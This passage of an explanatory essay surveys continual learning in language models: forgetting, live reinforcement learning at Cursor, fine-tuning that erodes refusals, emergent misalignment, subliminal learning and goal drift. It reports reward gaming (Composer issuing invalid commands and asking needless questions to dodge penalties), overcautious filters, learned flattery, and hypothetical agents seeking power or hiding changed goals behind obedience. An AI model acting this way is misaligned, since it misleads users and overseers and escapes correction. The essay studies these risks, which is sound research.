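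(a − 3)² + (a − 1)² + (b − 1)².

The result is *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, which misses the target for each task by 1. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that lowering *b* would make up for raising *a*. The method works better when the network has other weights that task A hardly depends on, because training on task B can change those instead.

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. In the toy network, training then minimises (a − 3)² + (a + b − 2)², which reaches zero at *a* = 3 and *b* = −1, the solution that training on B alone did not find.

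Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that replay becomes harder as a model accumulates experience, because the developer has to rehearse an ever larger collection of old data. Modern models also go through several rounds of training, so the mix of replayed data has to preserve both general knowledge and instruction-following. A company that builds on somebody else's model may not have the original data.

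### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues' own method is designed to limit each update to the weights that store the new fact. It uses a memory layer, a large table of slots that each hold a key and a value. For each token, the layer reads only the slots whose keys match best. This resembles the lookup in a key-value cache, except that training sets these keys and values and they stay in the model afterwards. The researchers' table had a million slots, and the layer did four separate lookups per token, reading 32 slots in each.

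Training every slot that the new data used still caused severe forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The method therefore ranks the slots with a formula borrowed from document search:

score(i) = [c(i) / Σ_j c(j)] × log[(N + 1) / (n_i + 1)].

The count c(i) is how often the new batch reads slot *i*, N is the number of batches in a sample of general text, and n_i is how many of those batches read the slot. Suppose N is 1,000. A slot that accounts for 1% of the new batch's reads but is also read by 900 of the general batches scores about 0.001. A slot that accounts for 0.2% of the new batch's reads but is read by only four general batches scores about 0.011, so it ranks higher. Training then updates only the values in the top-ranked slots.

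Even when a fact is confined to a few hundred slots, a reviewer can't read it there, because each slot holds only a list of numbers. One of the facts was that the cat in the television comedy *Rising Damp* was called Vienna. The question and its paraphrases had 169 slots in common, and changing 25 of them was enough for the model to answer correctly.

### How much do the methods forget?

Lin and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights on a sequence of 1,000 trivia facts. Training all the weights lowered the models' scores on a separate set of general questions by 89%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 11% for sparse memory. The models trained with sparse memory learned at least as many of the new facts as the others. When the researchers varied the settings of all three methods, sparse memory also gave the best combination of learning and retention.

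The test favoured sparse memory in one respect, because the researchers had trained the model with a memory layer from the start. Most existing models have no such layer. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to an already trained model with half a billion weights, then trained it on 60,000 medical exam questions. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

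| Method | Medical exam questions | General trivia | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| All weights | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

Sparse memory again preserved old abilities best, but it gained less than half as much on the exam as training all the weights did. LoRA might also have forgotten less if its training had stopped after the same small gain. The researchers had also trained the new memory layers on 50,000 general assistant replies before the medical training, but didn't test how much that step helped.

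The choice of slots also made a large difference. The sparse result in the table comes from a new ranking rule based on KL divergence. With Lin and colleagues' rule, the same design scored 34.6% on the exam, almost the same as its starting score. Replacing parts of the original network with memory layers, instead of adding the layers alongside, hurt general abilities and raised the exam score by only about one point.

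LoRA and full training did much less damage here than in the trivia experiment. Full training lowered the medical model's general trivia score by a little over a third, and LoRA lowered it by about a quarter. The studies used different models and tests, but the training data probably explain part of the difference. The trivia experiment used repeated paraphrases of a single fact, which all push the weights in the same direction, unlike the sixty thousand varied questions used to train the medical model. Learning from one user's correction is more like the trivia experiment.

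Neither study tested elastic weight consolidation or replay, so the results don't show how those methods would rank. Both studies used small models and tested mainly factual knowledge, but an agent would also need to keep its ability to write code, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

### Weights that change as the model reads

Some designs build the updates into the network itself. Google's Titans, first published in December 2024, places a small memory module beside a frozen core model and trains the module while the system reads. In simplified form, the module M learns to produce the value v_t when it receives the key k_t:

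M_t = α M_{t−1} − η ∇‖M_{t−1}(k_t) − v_t‖².

If the module already predicts the value well, the gradient is small and its weights hardly change. A surprising input changes them more. Setting α below 1 makes older content fade.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) classifies such training as a form of in-context learning, because what the module learns is lost when the context ends.

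Their own proposal divides the network's stored knowledge among blocks that update at different speeds. Block ℓ collects gradients over C_ℓ tokens and then takes a step:

θ_ℓ ← θ_ℓ − Σ_t η_t ∇L(θ_ℓ; x_t), once every C_ℓ tokens.

The block stays fixed between updates. Suppose a personal assistant reads 30,000 tokens a day and has three blocks, which update every 100, 10,000 and 1 million tokens. After a user corrects an account code, the first block changes almost at once, the second changes the same day, and the third may not change for a month. If later work overwrites the correction in a fast block, a slower block may still have it. Behrouz and colleagues argue that the correction can then return to the fast block, because training links the blocks' starting values.

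Whether the model retains what it learned depends on the version of the design. In one version, each fast block resets to its starting values when its context ends, so only slower blocks can retain what was learned.

HOPE, the model they built on this idea, also generates some of its own training targets and learning rates. Transformer reports that HOPE beat standard models on several benchmarks, but that the versions tested had only 760 million to 1.3 billion weights and that Google didn't test whether HOPE could learn new skills in real-world settings. Bing Liu, the textbook author, told Transformer that the design probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". He also warned that when several parts of a system learn at once, it is hard to tell which one caused an error. Behrouz himself doubted that the work was enough to solve continual learning.

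Self-modification can also be unstable. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which applies the design to images, found that unrestricted self-modifying updates hindered stable training, and added a control on the size of each step.

### Cursor's live training

Cursor trains Composer, its coding model, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version and converts their reactions into rewards. It then uses reinforcement learning to adjust all of Composer's weights, tests the new version, including on its own coding benchmark, and releases it if the results aren't significantly worse.

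Updating the model quickly keeps the training data close to the current model's behavior. Jackson and colleagues describe the reward as noisy and say that progress requires large batches, which Cursor can collect quickly because it has so many users. A company with a few hundred users would need much longer to collect as much data.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. The rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses became 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and Cursor, which sells the product, reported them without sample sizes or margins of error. But they show that a company can train a widely used coding model on live feedback without obviously making it worse.

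The training also encouraged behaviour that Cursor didn't want. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer could therefore avoid the bad reward for failing a task by issuing an invalid command, and it learned to do this on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

The other case was harder to recognise. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, so a reviewer who read one conversation might have seen nothing wrong. Cursor noticed the change by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and then altered the reward.

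Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating easier to catch than simulated training does, because real users complain when the work isn't done. The argument is convincing for failures users can see, but weaker for a security flaw that nobody finds for six months, because the user keeps the edit and it counts as a success in training.

Cursor can test each fixed version before release, but it has to fit those tests into a cycle of a few hours. It is also exploring versions for particular organisations.

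### Learning from one user's reactions

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests much smaller and more personal updates. Its system trains the model behind OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. After each action, a judge model looks at what happened next, such as the user's reply or a tool's output, and scores the action as good, bad or unclear.

If the reply explains what the agent should have done, the judge also writes a hint. Suppose a user says "you should have checked the file first." The system adds a hint about checking the file to the original prompt and sees how the model's predictions change. It then trains the model to behave that way without the hint. For each likely next token *v*, the strength of the push is

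A(v) = w(v) × clip[log π(v | prompt, hint) − log π(v | prompt), −C, C].

The factor w(v) gives more weight to tokens the model already tends to produce, and "clip" limits the difference to between −C and C. If the hint raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the difference in logarithms is about 1.39, which counts as 1 when C = 1. A hint carries more information than a score, but many replies contain nothing to base a hint on, so the full method trains on both hints and scores.

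Wang and colleagues tested the method with language models that played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. The student wanted homework answers that didn't look machine-written, without bold text, numbered lists or boxed results. The teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and the teacher wanted friendly comments. The method updated a model with 4 billion weights after every 16 training examples. The researchers counted how many sessions the model needed before its first reply suited the user in three sessions in a row. The table compares this count with the one for Mem0, the memory layer that stores lessons as text.

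| Simulated user | Weight updates, one shared model | Weight updates, one model per user | Text memory, one agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 11.6 | 19.2 | 13.4 |
| Teaching assistant | 8.2 | 11.8 | 16.0 |
| Teacher | 11.4 | 14.0 | 15.8 |

When the three users shared a model, weight updates were faster than text memory for all of them. When each user had a separate model, the averages were almost the same (15.0 sessions with weight updates and 15.1 with text memory), but text memory was clearly faster for the student. Sharing probably helped because the users' preferences were compatible. If two users wanted opposite styles for the same kind of request, their updates to a shared model would conflict.

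These preferences were also very easy to learn. The researchers counted grading as detailed if it was at least 100 tokens long, and they recognised friendliness by phrases such as "well done!" A user could state either preference in one sentence. The experiment measured how soon the model satisfied each user, but did not measure whether it lost other abilities.

The main text describes the simulated student as someone trying to avoid appearing to rely on AI, but the prompt in the appendix forbids the student from asking the model to hide its help, so it is unclear what the student asked for. If real users reward a model for disguising its work, this kind of training will reinforce that behavior, because the judge scores only whether the user got what they wanted.

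In a separate experiment with tools, the model's answers kept getting longer because the outcome reward didn't penalise length. By the end, half the answers hit the length limit and were cut off. Clipping reduced that share to a fifth. Choosing hints at random made training unstable, so the system writes several hints and picks the one that changes the model's likely next tokens least.

### Why weight updates from use remain rare

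Composer is a specialised coding model and OpenClaw-RL is a research system. By early October 2026, no major developer appeared to have released a general-purpose model that routinely updates its weights from its users' experience. The forgetting results are one reason for caution, and another is that updates may weaken a model's safety training.

Ordinary reactions are also hard to interpret. OpenClaw-RL's judge is instructed to count any request for a change as negative feedback and to score a tool call as good if the tool returns no error. A user who changes her mind about a colour therefore teaches the model that its first answer was wrong, and an agent that deletes the wrong file could earn a reward. As agents take on longer tasks, users will react less often. Jackson and colleagues expect those reactions to be clearer because they will concern a finished result, but each one will have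 to cover hours of decisions.

Privacy is another difficulty. The most useful sessions often contain customer records, unpublished code or personal messages. A model may later repeat text it was trained on, so a shared model trained on those sessions could reveal one customer's information to another. Replay makes this worse because, as Goyal and colleagues note, the developer has to store sensitive data to train on again.

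Giving each user a separate model would keep what is learned from one user from leaking to others, but it would take much more storage. A full copy of Llama-3.3-70B takes up 141 GB, so a million personal copies would need 141 million GB. A rank-16 adapter, which stores a small correction to the model's weights, would have about 207 million weights if it covered all the large matrices in the model's layers. Each adapter would take up about 0.4 GB, so a million would need roughly 400,000 GB. Adapters also let one server run the shared base model for many users at once and apply each user's correction separately.

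Each version has to be trained as well as stored. Wang and colleagues used eight processors to run and update one small model: four for training, two for answering users and two for the judge. When three people shared a model, they also shared those processors, and the model learned faster. But the teaching assistant was then grading homework with a model that the student's reactions had helped to train.

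## What do weight updates do to safety training?

Before release, a developer chooses what a model trains on, and can drop tasks that reward cheating and add examples of refusing dangerous requests. When the model's weights update during deployment, much of the new training data comes from its users' work, which nobody picked with safety in mind. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes this as another stage of training with a different objective, which is to do well at whatever job the agent has.

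Some jobs reward bad behaviour. The essay points out that people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and that people in sales often get better at manipulation. An agent that learns from users' ratings could likewise learn to flatter them, and one that learns from passing tests could learn to cheat. Cursor's Composer showed a mild version of this when it learned to issue invalid commands.

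The worry is that training on ordinary work damages what the model learned earlier about safety, and that a developer can't prevent the damage without choosing the training data. Experiments on small models support the first claim much better than the second.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on far fewer examples. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on harmless data could make it more likely to answer harmful requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new skill (the user's task) weakens an old one (refusing harmful requests).

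The researchers started with LLaMA2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and gave it safety training on 10,000 examples. Half were harmful requests paired with refusals, and half were harmless requests that look harmful. They then trained an adapter on one of three tasks: 5,000 maths word problems, 5,000 film reviews to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 programming exercises. Finally, they sent the model harmful requests from three standard collections and measured the attack success rate, the share of those requests that got a harmful answer.

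The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with six methods for preventing forgetting. Each pair of numbers gives the attack success rate followed by task accuracy, both in per cent.

| Method | How it protects refusals | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | Replays stored refusals and keeps the model's predictions on them close to the old ones | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
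| Refresh Learning | Replays stored refusals, with a brief unlearning step before each update | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that would weaken stored refusals | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Learning without Forgetting | Keeps internal states on the new data close to the old ones | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalises changes to important weights | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
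| MagMax | Merges the safety-trained and task-trained weights | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |

After ordinary training on maths, the model gave harmful answers to two thirds of the harmful requests. None of the maths problems had asked for anything dangerous, so neither a human reviewer nor a filter for harmful text would have found anything to remove. Limiting the adapter's size would not have preserved the model's refusals either, because its rank was already only 8.

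Training on film reviews did much less damage. One possible reason is that the model only had to label each review, whereas the maths and code examples taught it to answer every request in full. Alssum and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it matters for agents because they mostly carry out requests in full.

The three methods that use stored refusals kept the attack success rate below 2% on every task. They needed only 250 examples for maths and film reviews and 500 for code. DER lowered task accuracy by between 1 and 3 points. With elastic weight consolidation, 45% of attacks succeeded after training on maths, and the model lost more than half its accuracy on code.

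These results weaken the second part of the worry. Alssum and colleagues modelled a company that lets customers upload their own training data, so the company controls the training method but not the data. The developer of an agent that learns on the job would be in much the same position, so a few hundred stored refusals might do a lot to preserve the agent's safety training.

But the safety training here was a single stage of 10,000 examples, far less than a commercial model receives. More extensive safety training might survive training on maths problems better, or it might include subtler behaviour that replaying 250 refusals wouldn't protect. Refusals are also unusually easy to store and replay. Examples that cover honesty about failed work would be harder to collect, because what counts as honest depends on the details of each job.

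### When some of the data are harmful

Real users will sometimes ask an agent for harmful things and reward it for helping. Alssum and colleagues simulated this by making 10% of the training data harmful requests with compliant answers. After ordinary fine-tuning on this mix, attack success rose to 77% for maths, 78% for film reviews and 87% for code. The film-review task, which had done little damage without the harmful examples, was now no safer than maths.

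DER held the rates to 2.3%, 5.9% and 1.7%. With A-GEM, which had done well on clean data, the rates were 16.6%, 15.0% and 6.8%. A-GEM adjusts updates that conflict with the stored refusals, and here some of the training data directly contradicted those refusals.

With still more harmful data in the maths task, the methods separated further:

| Method | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 30% harmful |
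|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |

Learning without Forgetting seems to collapse when harmful data makes up somewhere between 10% and 20% of the total, but its figures need some caution. In the main results, its attack success rates on all three tasks are identical to the decimal with 10% harmful data and with clean data. That would be a surprising coincidence, and a copying error may be more likely.

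Replay also worked on two other models. On the maths task, DER cut the attack success rate from about 80% to 7.1% for Mistral-7B and 4.0% for Gemma-2B. With only 50 stored examples instead of 250, 3.5% of attacks on LLaMA2-7B succeeded after it was trained on the partly harmful maths data.

The protection also made models refuse more harmless requests, which task accuracy doesn't measure. When Alssum and colleagues tested models on harmless requests that look suspicious, those protected by DER refused 9–16% of the requests, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of DER's apparent safety may therefore come from refusing more of everything that looks dangerous. A company whose users complain about refusals would be tempted to weaken the protection.

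A developer could also try to filter out the harmful examples, but the filter would have to be very thorough. Alssum and colleagues cite 2023 work in which around 100 malicious examples were enough to break a model's safety training. They also cite a 2024 attack that got harmful training data past moderation filters by encoding it. Learning on the job makes filtering even harder. When a customer uploads a whole training set, the provider can look for patterns across it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an attacker could instead feed examples to a learning agent one at a time, and each might look innocent.

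### Narrow training with broad effects

Loss of refusals is easier to describe than emergent misalignment, since the model just stops doing something it used to do. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in areas the training didn't cover.

Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025, after training GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then sometimes gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, so the flawed code alone can't explain it. A common explanation is that training also changes the character the model plays. A model that learns to slip flaws past an unsuspecting user may become more like someone who would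 do that, and such a person would behave badly elsewhere too. Later experiments produced similar effects with other narrow data, such as bad medical advice.

In the billing project, suppose the agent learns that it can get a reward by changing a test's expected answer to match faulty code. The direct damage is more faulty code. If emergent misalignment also occurs, the agent might become less honest in its reports to customers, and a developer who checked only its coding would miss the change. The security-class result suggests that the effect also depends on what the agent thinks its users want. If the company has openly told the agent to ignore those tests, it may learn nothing about deceiving people from making the same edit.

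Experiments of this kind usually train models on data in which almost every example is bad. Live feedback would mix a few rewarded shortcuts with thousands of sessions of honest work, which might weaken the effect. Composer's shortcuts were narrow tricks and aren't evidence of a broader change in character.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to it. In the best-known example, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave one model a preference for owls, had it produce sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model's preference for owls also increased. The effect appeared mainly when both models came from the same starting model.

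A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let both models begin with weights θ₀, and suppose the first model has since moved by a small amount Δ, so its weights are θ₀ + Δ. On any input x, the two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how much each output changes with each weight. Suppose the second model takes one small training step to bring its output on x closer to the first model's, with squared error as the loss. The change in its weights is

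step = η Jᵀ J Δ,

where η is the learning rate. To see whether this step goes in the direction that the first model took, multiply it by Δ:

Δ · step = η ‖JΔ‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so the second model never moves away from the first model's change. It moves at least partly towards that change whenever their outputs on x differ, whether x concerns owls or numbers. If the models had different starting weights, their matrices J would differ, and combining them wouldn't give a squared length.

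The calculation covers only one small step, and it doesn't show that the second model will acquire any particular trait, since a step can overlap with Δ without including the part that produces the owl trait. But it explains why a trait may still spread after every mention of it is removed from the data.

Copies of a deployed agent share a starting model, so one copy's traits might spread to others trained on its output. Suppose one copy has learned from a customer who rewards flattery, and the developer later trains the other copies on transcripts of it assigning invoices to accounts. A reviewer would approve the transcripts because they contain only account numbers and short explanations, yet the other copies might become slightly more flattering. The size of this effect in practice is uncertain, because real transcripts also contain users' words and tool results, which don't come from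 the changed model.

### The same experience as memory or as weights

Most studies test either memory or weight updates, which makes the two hard to compare. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave both methods the same experience. The learner was a safety filter, a language model that blocks requests that seem harmful before another model can answer them.

The filter learned from pairs of requests on similar subjects, one harmful and one harmless. The harmful request was often disguised with a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's refusals). In the memory version, the system turned these pairs into written entries describing when to block a kind of attack and when to allow requests that resemble it. In the weight version, the researchers trained a rank-16 adapter on the same pairs. Both versions used Qwen3-8B.

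In the harder test, the filter learned from five jailbreak techniques and was then tried on a sixth. The table gives averages or ranges over the six techniques, each withheld in turn. The F1 score combines the share of harmful requests blocked with the share of harmless ones allowed, and it is low if either share is low.

| Filter | Harmful requests allowed | Harmless requests refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
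| Weight update, then no further learning | 0.9% | 17.5–20.4% | 88.9 |
| Memory, then no further learning | 23.5% | 2.5–5.0% | 84.8 |
| Memory that kept learning | 12.7% | 3.6–5.4% | 90.9 |

Choi and colleagues emphasise that memory outscored the weight update, 90.9 to 88.9, but the memory kept learning from the new attack during the test while the weights stayed fixed. When neither could keep learning, the weight update scored higher. The comparison supports learning during use, but it doesn't show that storing lessons as text works better than storing them in weights.

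The filter built with a weight update blocked nearly every attack but refused almost a fifth of harmless requests, while the filter that used a memory refused few harmless requests but allowed more attacks. A bank might therefore prefer the weight update, and a search engine might prefer the memory.

The memory's F1 score ranged from 85 to 98 across attack techniques the filter had already encountered. Choi and colleagues write that the two methods rank differently on known and new attacks, which implies that the weight update did better on known ones. In the tests with known attacks, it refused between 0.3% and 12.5% of harmless requests.

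The weight update did worst on requests from outside the experiment. The table shows how many requests each filter refused from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two sets of harmless requests that other researchers wrote to resemble harmful ones.

| Filter | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 16.0% | 56.9% |
| With memory | 9.1% | 33.5% |
| Weight update, tested above on known techniques | 26.9% | 65.0% |
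| Weight update, tested above on a withheld technique | 52.5% | 94.1% |

Memory made the filter better at recognising harmless requests, but the weight update made it worse. The same thing happened with LlamaGuard-3, which Meta had trained specifically as a filter. It refused 18.7% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard before the update and 85.1% after learning from several attack techniques.

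Examples of attacks made these filters too ready to refuse, whereas maths problems had made LLaMA2-7B too willing to comply. In both cases, a narrow set of examples changed how the model treated largely unrelated requests. An entry in memory affects only the requests that retrieve it, which probably explains much of the difference.

Choi and colleagues compared their own memory system with a plain form of weight updating that didn't mix in a broad sample of ordinary requests, so a more careful update might have done less damage. Other results suggest that the training method matters a great deal. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updated a safety filter for ten attacks, and the filter blocked a median of 100% of attacks with either small adapters or full training. Its median F1 score on familiar requests was 85% with adapters and 80% with full training. By contrast, *Evolving Contextual Safety* (2026)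 tested models that read images and reports that safety training with adapters raised refusals to nearly 100%, while the models answered almost none of the safe requests.

In tests with agents that use tools, memory also made the filter refuse more harmless tasks as it learned from each of the six attacks. The largest rise was from 5.1% to 17.0%, and in that case the share of harmful tasks the filter allowed fell from 73.9% to 34.5%.

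### From a few rounds to months of updates

Alssum and colleagues trained each model on a single task, in three passes over the data. Their results show that refusals can erode quickly, but not whether replay would still protect them after a thousand updates. Composer's cycle of about five hours would allow roughly 1,750 updates a year.

*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on six preferences in turn: following instructions, answering in a more human way, being harmless, being helpful, being safe, and giving truthful answers. The method puts less weight on examples the model already gets right and replays some earlier examples. It also shrinks the part of each update that overlaps with earlier updates before adding it to the weights.

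After training, a language model graded the answers for all six kinds of preference. LifeAlign averaged 57.4%, compared with 39.7% for plain sequential training and 49.1% for simple replay. A model trained on all six sets at once scored 57.0%, so learning them one after another seems to have done almost no harm. LifeAlign's lead over simple replay was smaller with other starting models, at 0.7 points for Mistral-7B and 3.5 points for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

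This is encouraging for a developer who wants to add new preferences without losing old ones. But Li and colleagues graded the quality of answers and didn't attack the model, so their results don't show whether it would still refuse a determined user. They also chose all six sets of preferences themselves. During deployment, the method could protect a bad preference just as well as a good one. If users taught an agent to flatter them in the third month, LifeAlign would treat flattery as a preference to preserve in the fourth month's training.

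Months of updates could also make the stored refusals less useful. The 250 examples that protected LLaMA2-7B came from the same collection as its original safety training, and they describe known dangers. An agent that gains new abilities may receive dangerous requests that nobody thought to include. The developer would have to keep adding refusals as the agent learned, and check each time that it hadn't started turning away ordinary customers. Li and colleagues leave live deployment to future work, and their six rounds of training would amount to about thirty hours of updates on Composer's schedule.

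## Could learning during deployment change an agent's goals?

An agent that keeps learning might come to pursue goals its developer never intended, which researchers call goal drift. Training on bad examples could cause this, as in emergent misalignment, and so could the agent's own reasoning, if it thinks about its goals and saves its conclusions. The case for drift through reasoning is mostly theoretical. Experiments have shown agents departing from their instructions, but the published results don't yet show an agent reasoning its way to a new goal and keeping it.

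### Habits, beliefs and goals

Suppose the billing agent used to block releases that failed the double-charging test, but after some months it starts letting them through. It may have picked up a habit of continuing after tests fail. It may have come to believe that this test is out of date. Or it may no longer care much whether customers pay twice.

A simple model of choice separates beliefs from goals. An agent that weighs its options picks the action *a* with the highest expected value,

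EV(a) = Σ_o P(o | a) V(o),

where P(o | a) is how likely the agent thinks outcome *o* is if it takes that action, and V(o) is how much it values the outcome. Language models don't literally do this sum, but it shows what learning could change. Say that releasing on time is worth 1, delaying is worth 0, and charging customers twice has a cost that the agent subtracts.

| Agent | Chance that the fault is real | Cost of double charging | Value of releasing | Value once someone proves the fault is real |
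|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 50% | 10 | −4 | −9 |
| With a changed belief | 5% | 10 | 0.5 | −9 |
| With a changed goal | 50% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent with the changed belief and the agent with the changed goal both release the code, so a log of their actions would look the same. Proof that the fault is real would stop the first agent but not the second. An agent acting from habit might stop if someone reminded it to check for the fault.

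Several experiments have found something like a changed habit. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's traits, such as thrift or impatience, then assigned them tasks where those traits should not matter. The memories changed the settings agents chose when they called tools. Across eight models, the rate of degraded settings was 38–83% with these memories and 5–12% with neutral ones. The agents still did their assigned task, but badly, much like the agents in *The Memory Trap* that overapplied their notes.

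Researchers often count a change in behaviour as goal drift even when the agent's goals haven't changed. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, defines goal drift as behaviour moving away from the original instructions because of biases that build up in memory. Drift in this sense is easy to measure, but the definition doesn't distinguish an agent whose goals have changed from one that has become careless.

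### How questioning a subgoal could lead to questioning a goal

The argument from reflection starts from the fact that an agent on a long task has to check whether each step still serves its purpose, or it will waste hours on a step that no longer matters. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), AI safety researcher Seth Herd describes a hypothetical agent that sorts product reviews into real and fake. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system about as capable as a person at most intellectual work.) When the agent finishes, it asks why it was sorting them, and answers that it needed to judge the product. It asks why again, and answers that the user requested it.

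The agent will usually stop there and hand over its results. But it could go further and ask why it follows users' requests. Herd argues that only a label distinguishes the user's request from the subgoals the agent has learned to question. The agent's highest aims are also vague, because they exist only as tendencies that training left in its weights. Clarifying them could therefore seem as useful as clarifying an ambiguous request.

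*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists four things that might push an agent to this point:

- **Conflicting goals.** Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims sometimes clash. The agent might settle the clash by ranking one above the others.
- **The developer's own training.** Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document setting out the values the company wants the model to have, expresses the hope that Claude will endorse those values after careful reflection. That invites Claude to examine all of them.
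- **New situations.** If nobody has formed a clear preference about a case, the agent can't simply follow human preferences. It has to work out what people would want.
- **Changed concepts.** An agent that values conscious welfare might conclude that consciousness, as people usually understand it, doesn't exist. It would then have to decide what, if anything, to value in its place.

Ordinary training only partly protects against changes in a model's goals. Reinforcement learning on long tasks penalises a model that abandons its goal midway, because it then fails the task. But Herd points out that the penalty ends once the model no longer changes goals in training, so the training may be only just strong enough to keep goals stable in the situations it covered. The same training also rewards the model for questioning its subgoals skilfully.

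Without memory, an agent loses whatever it decides about its purpose when the session ends. If it can save a harmful conclusion about its goals where later sessions will load it, one such session may be enough to change its goals in those later sessions. Suppose one session in 10,000 ends in such a conclusion. Over 10,000 independent sessions, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

An agent might also try to protect its goals from further change. If it has several open-ended goals, it may notice that its future self could neglect one of them, which gives it a reason to rank them and record the ranking. Herd once hoped that this would lock in good goals early. He now thinks that is unlikely by default, because an agent has to examine which of its goals is most important before it can protect that goal. When he discussed these questions with Claude Opus 4.1, the model raised the idea of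 preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. This single conversation doesn't show that a model would act on the idea.

### New beliefs with the same weights

An agent's behaviour can change as if it had rejected a goal, even if it hasn't. Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that a system with memory will gather new beliefs during deployment, and that these can change its effective goals without changing its weights.

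For example, suppose developers have trained an agent never to harm a person. It routinely shuts down old copies of other agents to save money, as instructed. After a long research project, it saves the conclusion that advanced AI agents are a kind of person. Shutting down a copy now looks like a violation of its rule against harm. In the model of choice above, the agent's values are the same and only its estimate of whether the action harms a person has changed.

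Philosophers have revised their values in this way. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives the example of Derek Parfit, who came to think that personal identity involves nothing beyond psychological continuity. From this belief about the self, he inferred that no sharp boundary separates a person's future self from other people, and he drew the demanding conclusion that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future welfare and not at all about the welfare of others.

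A developer could correct a false belief by editing the note that records it, at least if the lesson is still in one place. A conclusion like the one about AI agents is harder to correct because it is not obviously false, and a reviewer can't check it against a staff directory. The developer would have to decide which interpretations of "person" or "harm" the agent may adopt without asking.

### Value systematisation

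Reflection might also replace many values with one. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a process in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader value. His main human example is utilitarianism. Most people think they should keep promises, help friends and avoid cruelty. Some come to believe that all these rules matter because they promote welfare, and then make welfare their main concern. Their new value leads to the same choices as the old ones in most everyday cases but can require very different choices in unusual ones, such as breaking a promise to a friend to help a larger number of strangers.

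In Ngo's account, the pressure towards simplicity, which favours one broad value that gives an answer in every case, competes with the pressure towards conservatism, which favours keeping existing values and goals. Utilitarians, for example, accept conclusions that most people find repugnant because they put a lot of weight on simplicity.

Training might leave an AI agent with a liking for learning new things, getting access to more tools, and keeping spare resources. Each helps with ordinary work, and none is alarming. The agent could then reflect on what they have in common and conclude that it values gaining power, which made each of them useful. From then on, it would have reason to seek power even when no task requires it. The same process could also produce a good result. Ngo suggests that obedience and human morality might combine into a goal of doing what people would have wanted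 under ideal conditions.

A change in an agent's goals could be hard to detect, because the agent might keep obeying its users only because obedience serves its new goal for now. Ngo compares this to a politician who promises to govern well and thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning. The change might therefore come after the agent has passed its tests, when it meets a situation unlike any it was tested on.

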